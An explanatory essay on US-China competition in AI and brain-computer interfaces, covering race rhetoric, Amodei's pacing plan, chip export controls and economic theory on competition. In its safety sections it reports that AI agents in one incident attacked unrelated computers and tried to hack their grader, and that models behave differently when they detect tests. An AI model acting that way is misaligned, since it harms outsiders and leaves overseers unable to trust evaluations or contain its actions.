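# Rivalry with China over AI and brain-computer interfaces, and whether it speeds up or endangers safe development

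## AI, brain-computer interfaces and the idea of a race

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both want to lead in brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that link brain activity to a computer. Politicians in Washington usually call this competition a race. Some observers think the race brings useful knowledge and safer technology sooner. Others think it makes developers careless, or doubt that it is a race at all. Much of the disagreement is about what people mean by "race" and "safe", and about how the two technologies work.

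### The vocabulary of AI

The argument about AI mostly concerns general-purpose systems, which can write, program, answer questions and operate a computer. Frontier models are the most capable of these systems at a given time. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts that grew out of an intergovernmental summit. This cost limits the number of contenders.

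Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Bengio and colleagues define it slightly more strictly, as AI that can do this for all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. However, the news agency IANS reported that on September 29, 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, so a US government document about "SI" may refer to ordinary AI, such as a chatbot.

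### How a brain-computer interface works

Researchers have worked on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) since at least the early 1970s, and the first person received an implanted one in the late 1990s, according to *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), an assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's research and audit agency. Nerve cells communicate by electrical charges, which electrodes pick up. A decoder, now a machine-learning program, works out from these signals what the person is trying to do. A device then does it, for example by moving a cursor, closing a robotic hand or speaking a word in a synthetic voice.

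The decoder needs training on each user, because no two brains give the same signals. Typically the person attempts or imagines a movement on cue many times, and the program finds the pattern that separates those moments from rest. A trial of the Stentrode, an implant made by the US company Synchron, is a simple example. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* (Chetty, Kacker and colleagues, 2025) describes five people with paralysis who tried to make a fist or press down with their feet, as if on a gas pedal. During the attempt, brain activity between 30 and 200 cycles per second grew stronger, and the system turned the change into the equivalent of a mouse click. One click at a time is slow, but enough to operate a computer. Other implants have decoded attempted speech.

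GAO found that AI shortens the tedious calibration of BCIs and that language models can guess the word a user is trying to write, much as a phone keyboard does. Some BCIs also stimulate the brain, for instance to restore a lost sense. GAO left those out of its assessment, but people in the debate over China use "BCI" to include them.

### Where the electrodes go

The cortex, the brain's outer layer, lies beneath a tough membrane called the dura, then the skull, then the scalp. Each layer between an electrode and the nerve cells weakens the signal, but placing the electrode beneath more layers adds risk.

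| Position of the electrodes | What they pick up | What it takes to put them there |
|---|---|---|
| On the scalp, in a cap or headband | Blurred activity of large areas, mixed with noise from eyes and muscles | No surgery, but daily setup |
| Outside the dura, under the skull | Activity of local groups of nerve cells, through the membrane | An opening in the skull |
| On the brain surface, under the dura | Activity of local groups of nerve cells | An opening in the skull and the dura |
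| In a blood vessel beside the cortex | Activity of groups of nerve cells near the vessel | A catheter through a vein in the neck |
| Inside the brain tissue | Single nerve cells as well as groups | An opening in the skull and the dura, and electrodes that pierce the cortex |

*Measuring motor intent for BCI control* (Chetty, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports the first direct comparison of scalp and blood-vessel recordings in a human. The one participant, a man with the nerve disease ALS, wore a 64-channel cap while Synchron's Stentrode recorded from inside a blood vessel. The scalp electrodes sit about 14 to 20 millimeters from the cortex, while the center of the implant is 6 millimeters away on average. Compared channel by channel, the implant showed a stronger response to attempted movement in some frequency bands. Interference spoiled 4.75% of trials in the scalp recordings and 0.25%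 in the implant recordings. Neither method could reliably tell the left ankle from the right. Because the study had only one patient and the research team lists Synchron among its affiliations, the result is best treated as a first measurement.

Electrodes inside the tissue offer the richest signal, and companies are adding more of them. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, and a Paradromics unit has 421 fine wires that reach 1.5 millimeters into the cortex, according to *Advances in large-scale electrophysiology with high-density microelectrode arrays*. The Stentrode has 16 electrodes. But deeper implants do not always perform better. Precision Neuroscience fits 1,024 electrodes on a film that rests on the brain surface, and in 2023 a surface implant produced faster communication than any in-tissue implant had, according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of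 Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*. That year's in-tissue study used a much larger vocabulary, so the two speeds are hard to compare.

Going through a blood vessel avoids opening the skull but has its own risks. *Advances in Neuromodulation and Digital Brain–Spinal Cord Interfaces for Spinal Cord Injury* reports a 3% risk of blood clots and a need for patients to take blood-thinning drugs.

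### What "safe" means for each technology

Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious use or malfunction. Malicious use is the more familiar danger. Criminals already use AI for fraud and blackmail, and both criminal groups and state-linked attackers use it to break into computers. The graver worry is that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice do so.

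The malfunction that most alarms researchers is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. This risk is closely tied to alignment, the degree to which a system uses its abilities in line with human intentions. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they reviewed were not yet capable of escaping control, but their evidence ended in late 2025, and models have become considerably more capable since. They also noted that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This can weaken a developer's claim to have tested its model thoroughly, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will pass.

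The surgical risks of brain implants include infection and rejection, according to GAO's earlier briefing, *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2022). *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, reports that many implants stop working properly after the first year as signals fade or batteries and other parts fail. Results from the Stentrode trial were more hopeful. Chetty and colleagues found that most signals stayed steady or drifted only slowly over six months in two patients and a year in three, although a year is still short for someone who may need the device for life.

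Experts told GAO that some trial participants had working BCIs removed because nobody would pay for medical support after the trial ended.

Brain-computer interfaces also raise privacy concerns, because the companies that sell them may obtain users' neural data without their real understanding or consent. Neural data means recordings of a person's brain activity and whatever others infer from them. GAO warned that hackers could also expose this data and interfere with how a device functions.

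A badly made implant injures the person who agreed to have it. Few people face that risk at present, because neural implants are available only to people with certain medical needs, according to GAO's *On the Horizon* (2026). A dangerous AI model, however, can hurt people who never used it, in countries that had no say in its release. We can therefore infer little about one field from evidence that haste is tolerable in the other.

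### Three contests under one name

People use "race" for several contests at once, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

Newspapers report the race as a contest to reach a capability first. The lead is usually measured as the time a follower would need to match the leader's present capability. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem in steps before answering, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did the same. Arbel and Tokson (2026) use this episode in *The AI Race Isn't Real* to argue that leads in AI are short because knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but rivals learned from the release alone that the approach worked. Knowledge also spreads through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and through distillation, the training of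 one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

A country that invents a technology second can still gain more from it if its factories and hospitals adopt it sooner. The obstacles to adoption are often mundane. NSCEB staff complain that even if US regulators approved an implantable BCI, few patients would get one, because Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled Americans, has no active coverage for it. The contest over adoption has no finish line, and one country's success need not be the other's loss. For example, Chinese patients can regain the use of a hand without taking anything away from American patients.

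The word "race" fits military competition best, because armed forces measure themselves against each other. Officials have also been most open about trading care for speed in this area. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". NSCEB staff mention a military use for BCIs as well, in which soldiers would steer swarms of drones by thought.

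The distinction matters because a policy that helps in one contest can hurt in another. Giving a model away speeds its spread through the economy but also makes its capabilities available to every rival. American policy documents still tend to treat the contests as one. In its AI Action Plan, the White House reasoned that the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" would set global standards and gain both the economic and the military benefits.

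### How the framing took hold

In July 2017 China's State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. American officials have cited it ever since. Trump signed the first US executive order on AI in 2019, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025) presents that order as recognizing what AI leadership means for the economy and national security. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, warned in its final report of March 2021 that the United States was unprepared to compete in the AI era, and named China as the challenger. In October 2022 the Biden administration responded to the rivalry by restricting exports to China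 of advanced chips and the machines that make them.

The United States had some AI safety regulation while it competed with China. Biden required AI companies to report basic safety information to the government, but Trump rescinded that order when he returned to office in January 2025 and made American "dominance" in AI the stated aim. The AI Action Plan, published that July under the title *Winning the Race*, compared the competition to the space race and promised to cut red tape. Republicans are not the only ones to use this language. Arbel and Tokson quote Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, warning that a country that falls behind China on AI will fall behind everywhere.

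By 2026 the idea of a race was directly shaping decisions about safety. According to Fortune's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026), Trump postponed signing an order on AI in May because he feared it might reduce America's advantage, then signed another less than two weeks later.

On September 12, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. This approach, pacing, would deliberately slow the growth of AI capability without stopping all research. When a reporter asked Trump about the idea the next day, he said that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some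 guardrails" but also said that losing the edge over China would be a national security threat.

Trump repeated the slogan at the United Nations that month while rejecting global controls on AI, and again on September 29. That day, he and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on internal safety controls and outside audits. IANS quotes Trump as saying there would be a winner and a loser, and probably no second place.

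The same phrasing is now used about brain implants. NSCEB staff wrote in September 2026 that whoever leads in BCIs will have a strategic advantage in health, the economy and national security. Their main evidence was China's approval in March of an implantable BCI for commercial use, the first such approval by any country.

### Four answers

One view of how the rivalry affects safe development is that the United States has to keep its lead, because the country in front can set the rules and has time to be careful. Trump made a version of this claim in Ireland, saying that winning would itself help with the risks. The argument depends on the lead being long enough to leave time for safety work, and on the leading country choosing to use the time that way.

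Another argument for rivalry is that laboratories learn from competing. They try more approaches, expose each other's mistakes and bring treatments to patients sooner, and some of what they learn is about safety. This argument settles the matter only if they gain that safety knowledge before the dangers arise.

Critics reply that racing endangers everyone through a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its precautions because the others might. They usually propose pacing development instead. An agreement between rival states to do this would need verification, a way for each side to check that the other is complying.

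The last answer is that the race is overstated. On this view, China may not be pursuing the same goal, a lead in AI doesn't last long, and companies that cite competition with China often do so to avoid regulation. People who hold this view can still think the danger is real. Arbel and Tokson, for example, argue that AI has no finish line, but that governments that act as if it has one can create the race they fear.

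## The case for keeping ahead of China

Two camps in the United States argue for staying ahead of China in AI, for different reasons. President Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent see winning as the goal and think that slowing AI development at home helps Beijing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks a lead would give American companies time, some of which they could use to make their systems safe.

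### Winning as the goal

If whoever wins AI wins everything that matters, as Trump's slogan suggests, then delay is the main danger. The day after he brushed off the idea of an AI slowdown while in Ireland, Trump wrote on social media that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He called the opposition to AI and data centers a conspiracy that pleased only China. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) also quotes Speaker Johnson, who said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China". On this reasoning, compulsory testing helps China because it slows American developers but not Chinese ones.

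Bessent went further, saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Taken literally, this means that no danger at home could justify falling behind, not even losing control of the technology. Some commentators agreed with the White House. Leavy (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Trump's instincts about technology are often correct.

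People who want to keep ahead of China don't necessarily object to companies being careful. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the laboratories to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He said they should stop pretending to need anyone's permission, and that they had a selfish motive to slow down because they would be liable if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. So the dispute with Amodei is largely about whether the government should impose a slowdown.

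### A lead as time for safety

The second version is older than Amodei's essay of September 2026. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that every month of lead would matter for safety, because rivals in a tight race would abandon caution out of fear of each other.

In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Amodei argued in ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* that if the United States and China were evenly matched, nothing would stop either from pushing on, because that would be the rational choice for both. He accepted the usual objection to American AI legislation, that China would get ahead if the United States slowed itself. But a country two years ahead could perhaps use six months of that lead to work on safety and still be in front. American companies can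 restrain one another because the same law binds them all. No authority binds the American and Chinese governments in this way, so Amodei was skeptical that they could cooperate, though he thought they should try.

A country can get two years ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei preferred holding the rival back, because speeding up uses the time that safety work needs. He returned to the idea in a January 2026 essay, arguing that limits on chip sales to China would give democracies a "buffer" in which to build more carefully, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026).

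By September Amodei wanted to start using that time by slowing development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

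His plan has three steps, which he said need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step at once, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government help, because competition law stands in the way of some such agreements.
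3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. The New Indian Express describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

The plan's main condition concerning China is that a slowdown among American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian states, as quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei reasoned that if they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad. He also wanted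 tighter security at AI companies and action against unauthorized distillation. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his forecast that these measures, if done well, would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

### The argument in four premises

1. Advanced AI will give decisive power to whoever leads in it.
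2. A Chinese lead would be worse than an American one.
3. A country with a wide lead can afford to be careful.
4. Controls on chips and know-how can keep the lead wide.

Trump and Bessent need only the first two. Amodei needs all four.

To support the first premise, Amodei compares a data center to a country of 10 million people, each as able as a Nobel laureate in any field. Such a population would speed up science and the economy, and it could analyze intelligence or steer swarms of drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a better model would lead to military domination. Drones need minerals, factories, energy and trained units, and China might lead in some of these while the United States leads in models. He would take the claim more seriously if it were about a specific gap, such as the ability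 to launch cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that American systems could neither detect nor counter. The premise is much more plausible for a gap like that than for a few months' lead on a test of general ability.

Amodei gives two reasons for the second premise. Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and even if those projects avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily. Shultz rejects the first reason. He argues that Amodei has no evidence that Chinese developers are unconcerned about alignment, and that American companies are hardly preventing the risks, since OpenAI had disclosed six more cases of worrying model behavior that same week. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from late 2026, gives Amodei some support. It observes that Anthropic and OpenAI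 often keep their strongest models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories appear to rush theirs out, though a company can have commercial reasons for holding a model back.

The second reason, about power, doesn't depend on how careful anyone is. Shultz accepts that China uses AI for censorship and surveillance and could misuse it in other ways, but he points out that it is the United States that now relies on AI for military dominance. A reader in a third country may therefore find the premise less obvious than an American does. In a related point about India, The New Indian Express argues that every measure for slowing China would slow other countries too.

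### What a twelve-month lead buys

If a leader 12 months ahead stops improving its models for six months to test them, and the follower keeps its usual pace, the leader will still be six months ahead when it resumes work. If the two had started level, the one that paused for testing would have fallen six months behind.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| What happens during the six months of testing | Lead that remains |
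|---|---|
| The follower keeps its usual pace | 6 months |
| The follower advances one and a half times as fast | 3 months |
| The follower keeps its pace, but the lead was really 7 months | 1 month |
| The follower advances at half its pace, because it has fewer new American models to learn from | 9 months |

The last row matters because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this as a reason for US restraint, since that restraint would also slow China.

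A leader can also use up its six-month lead gradually, by working at half speed for a year. Either way, it can use those months only once. If the next generation of models needs another six months of testing, the leader will have no lead left for it unless the lead has grown in the meantime.

Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but his plan limits the slowdown to the length of the US lead. ChinaTalk estimates from public releases that China is about six or seven months behind. A lead that short doesn't allow even a one-year delay if China keeps its pace. The plan therefore works only if controls make the lead much longer or if China also slows down, with or without an agreement.

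### Chips as the main instrument

Developers train and run frontier models on large numbers of specialized chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the most advanced production lines need machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, builds. Because there are so few suppliers, the United States and its allies can restrict China's access to the chips. Under export controls that began in October 2022, companies need a license to sell China chips that exceed performance limits set by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for the Chinese market, and the department then tightened the limits.

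Trump has since loosened the controls. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best at the time, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that it would review export applications for chips of this class case by case, rather than presume refusal, and capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Advanced chipmaking machines and Nvidia's newest chips stayed off limits.

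Pressure to tighten export controls grew again during 2026. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic called for stricter controls in July, arguing that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation. ChinaTalk thought Chinese laboratories might soon lose access to the computing power they rent abroad. In November, Amodei still wanted the United States to hold "the line on export controls" while seeking coordination with China on safety (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

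The effect of chip controls on the American lead can be roughly estimated in months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, and that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, as ChinaTalk reports. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage adds one to two years, or three and a half to seven months per doubling. On these figures, chip sales that doubled China's computing power would shorten the American lead by three to seven months, which is a lot if the whole lead is seven months. But no plausible tightening of chip sales would by itself add several years.

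Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025, arguing that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Supporters of the H200 sales similarly argue that China will stay dependent on American chips if it buys them. Huang has an interest in selling chips, but the Chinese government also seems to see dependence as a weakness. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officials had told shipping agents that the H200 was not permitted.

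Amodei's answer depends on timing, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. In the January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for AI probably falls within those years. If so, controls could slow China when it matters most, even if they speed up its chip industry in the long run. The case for controls weakens, and Huang's point becomes stronger, if powerful AI arrives later than Amodei expects or if its effects take decades to spread through the economy.

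### Whether the leader spends its lead

The third premise is the weakest part of the argument. A wide lead permits caution but doesn't guarantee it, and the current US government has said that it won't slow down. Trump has claimed a lead over China of at least a year. By Amodei's reasoning, that leaves several months for safety work, but Trump treats the lead as something to protect and as evidence that the present approach works. If a year isn't enough to make him slow down, it is hard to say what lead would be, because someone who believes that winning is everything always has a reason to want a longer one.

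The American industry as a whole has a lead over China, but each company decides for itself whether to slow down, and the companies compete with one another. A laboratory that is a year ahead of its Chinese rivals but only a month ahead of an American one would fall behind the American one if it spent six months on testing. Amodei's second step is meant to solve this, but it needs government support, which Trump and Johnson have so far refused.

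Sacks's suggestion that companies slow down on their own has the same problem, even if fear of lawsuits makes them more careful. As The New Indian Express argues, liability applies only after the harm is done. The agents in the OpenAI incident also attacked outsiders, and customers don't consider outsiders' losses when choosing a product.

There are some signs of voluntary restraint. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November, and Amodei said the company had many times given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission, though this is his account of his own company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the warning about commercial pressure but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to pace and is preparing to sell shares to the public. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company endorsed the essay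 within 48 hours, but none specified a pace. Amodei himself said in January that AI is such a "glittering prize" that civilization would struggle to restrain it at all.

Extra time may still be worth having, even if it ends up being wasted. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues favor extending the lead, though they aren't certain that pacing is wise. They want the United States to have time to manage risks if it needs it, and more leverage in negotiations. This defense is reasonable as long as the effort to stay ahead doesn't itself add to the danger.

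### The case against racing, and Beijing's reply

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the view that a powerful country serves its own interest by speeding up to build AGI before its competitors. They argue that racing substantially raises the risk of catastrophe, partly because it makes nuclear conflict more likely and partly because it makes safety research less likely to work. They also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. In their view, cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

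The objection about safety research applies directly to Trump's version. Amodei can reply that he wants to slow American developers down and hold China back by other means, which is nearly the opposite of racing. He can also say that a rival could do great harm without dominating completely.

The nuclear objection is harder for Amodei to answer, because it concerns the size of the lead as well as the speed of the race. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* asks American readers to imagine China ahead by an uncertain margin, with its progress becoming harder for the United States to see. The essay concludes that pushing to win would be a blunder even if American superintelligence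 stayed under perfect control. A supporter of the lead could answer that China might be just as tempted to strike in a close race, but that wouldn't make it any safer to widen the lead for three to five years, as Amodei hopes.

Beijing's reply was quick and hostile. According to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China, and a foreign ministry spokesman warned that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, found the plan contradictory because Amodei admits that global pacing needs China's cooperation while proposing to cut China off from chips and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest, since cheap open-weight Chinese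 models compete with its own.

The commercial interest is real, but it doesn't show that any of the four premises is false, and Chinese critics have their own interest in cheaper access to chips. Xiang's charge of contradiction is more serious. Amodei's best answer is that rivals can restrict each other's technology and still make agreements about weapons. Western governments kept an embargo on advanced technology to the Soviet bloc while Washington and Moscow signed the test ban treaty of 1963 and the first SALT agreement on missiles in 1972. However, by 1972 the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range missiles, so both sides had something comparable to give up. A China that the United States was deliberately keeping several years behind would have less to offer, and might well prefer to catch up before negotiating.

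## The case that competition produces knowledge

Some people think close rivals are useful, because two competitors discover things that neither would have found alone. Supporters of a long American lead treat a close rival as a danger, but if some of those discoveries are about safety, a country that leaves its rivals far behind may learn more slowly how to build AI safely.

### Competition as a way of finding out

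Hayek (2002), in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, a translation of a 1968 lecture, argued that competition makes sense only when nobody knows the result beforehand, just as it would be absurd to hold a sports contest or award a poetry prize if everyone already knew the winner. In a market, each firm acts on its own guess, often using skills and local knowledge that it couldn't write down for a government agency. Prices and profits then show which guesses were good, and other firms must copy the successful ones or lose income. A planner can use only what the planner knows, so competition usually produces results that nobody would have aimed for.

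In AI, the argument goes, no ministry or single laboratory could have known in advance which methods would work, including methods for making models behave well. OpenAI trained its early chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, while Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, replaced some human ratings with a written list of principles. Because both methods are in use, researchers can compare the results.

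Hayek admitted that nobody can test the theory in the cases that matter, because nobody knows what there was to discover. The best available evidence is that societies that rely on competition have done better than others. He also conceded that competition is costly, but thought it should be compared only with other methods that people could really use, not with an all-knowing planner.

Hayek's lecture is mainly about how markets discover temporary facts, such as which goods are scarce, and he explicitly set aside technological progress. The case for rivalry in AI depends on the broader claim that competition also creates new knowledge through innovation. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (Witt, 2013) attributes that claim to market liberalism in general.

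### Why the curve turns down

In economists' classic models of patent races, competition speeds up invention and leads firms to move early, according to a short review in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). But more competition doesn't always help innovation.

In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues followed 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, since firms with strong competitors can't charge much above cost. An industry's competition score is 1 minus its profit margin, so a 5% margin gives a score of 0.95. Innovation rose with competition up to a score of about 0.95, which was also the typical industry's score,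 and then fell. The pattern held when they used privatizations, the European single market and monopoly rulings to isolate changes in competition that had little to do with innovation.

Their explanation is that competition affects leaders and laggards differently. Suppose that an industry has two companies, and that a company one step ahead of its rival earns 100. The other numbers here are also invented:

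| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each company when they are level | 40 | 10 |
| Profit of a company one step behind | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from pulling ahead of a level rival | 60 | 90 |
| Gain from catching up with a leader | 40 | 10 |

Strong competition makes it less profitable for companies to be level, so level companies work harder to get ahead. It also gives a laggard less reason to catch up, because catching up only makes it level. When competition is weak, laggards soon catch up and the companies then stay level for a long time, so some extra competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already strong, one company quickly pulls ahead and the other has little reason to follow. The industry then spends most of its time with a discouraged laggard, so still more competition slows innovation.

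The theory gives some support to those who welcome a close AI race. In the model, industries where laggards can easily copy reach a higher peak of innovation, and they reach it under stronger competition. In the British data, industries with closely matched firms produced more innovation at every level of competition. AI companies copy one another quickly, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released o1.

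However, the leader in the model does no research, because its rival would automatically copy its previous advance. Leading AI companies clearly do research. A government that fears losing may also keep funding a laggard's research when profits alone wouldn't justify it, so the downward part of the curve may not apply to a contest between states. Patent counts also include inventions that don't make anything safer.

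### Sputnik and public money

Rivalry between states can also persuade governments to pay for science. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and the United States created NASA the next year. In four years Congress doubled federal research spending and tripled funding for basic research, according to *Federal Funding of Scientific Research*, a timeline from The Science Coalition, a university lobby group. Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft of *Moonshot* reports that NASA's budget rose from about $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 dollars.

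The amount of useful knowledge this money bought is harder to estimate. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War. They excluded changes made in response to the state of the economy and tracked productivity for 15 years after each remaining change. They estimate that nondefense research returned 140 to 210 percent and accounts for about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the war, though the gains became clear only after 8 to 15 years. They name Sputnik as one of the events that led to spending on nondefense research. They found little evidence of lasting gains from defense research, perhaps because much of it is classified, or because more of the money goes to developing products than to basic science.

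The moon program itself did less for the economy. Its effects are hard to measure because NASA hired companies that were already good at the work. To get around this, Kantor and Whalley (2025), in the published version of *Moonshot*, used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify American industries and counties that held patents in the same technologies before 1958, then compared their later growth with that of others. They said in an interview (American Economic Association, *Technological spillovers*, 2025) that the industries with these patents grew by 35 to 50 percent, but that neighboring industries gained nothing and the companies didn't become much more productive. Each dollar of spending added about 30 cents to local output, while government spending in general adds 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026). Kantor attributes this to NASA's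 engineers combining existing ideas and speeding up their development without adding much new knowledge.

The study covers manufacturing and, according to the 2023 draft, misses any benefits from NASA's spending at universities and its own research centers. This may explain part of the gap between the two results. Universities also benefited from military money. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that after the Defense Department cut its university funding by nearly two-thirds between 1970 and the mid-1970s, the number of university scientists, new PhDs and research results fell. So rivalry can lead governments to fund lasting knowledge, but the result depends heavily on what they buy.

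Competition with China hasn't yet had the same effect on the US science budget. The Stimson Center's *Reverse Sputnik* (2026) argues that Washington is cutting research while Beijing expands it. Trump's budget proposal for fiscal year 2026 included $181.4 billion for research and development, 6% less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Congress makes the final decision, and private companies pay for most frontier AI work, but supporters of rivalry can't assume that it will bring a new surge of publicly funded science.

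### Different designs

Rivals who face different obstacles tend to look for different solutions. Export controls have left Chinese developers short of the best chips, and Stanford researchers found that they concentrated on models that need less computing power, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. One method they use is mixture of experts, in which a model has many specialized parts but uses only a few of them for any given word. The idea is older than the chip controls, but the shortage gave Chinese laboratories a strong reason to refine it.

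City News Service's *China's AI Labs Are Betting the Future Is Open* (2026) gives a more recent example. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It uses a new design, Kimi Delta Attention, to make a model of that size cheaper to run. American companies with plenty of chips had less need to seek such savings, though they can use them too. Makers of brain implants have also tried very different designs.

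Xiao objects in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race leads to duplicated effort and undermines the international exchange that AI research depends on. Hayek would reply to the first objection that some duplication is unavoidable when no one knows which attempt will succeed. He has no similar reply to the second, because in his account competitors learn by seeing and copying each other's successes.

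### Why Chinese companies give their models away

Competition can also make companies more open. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the model's weights could let other organizations run K3 on their own machines and spread it much further (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models until the success of open-weight competitors forced the company to change course, and it released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

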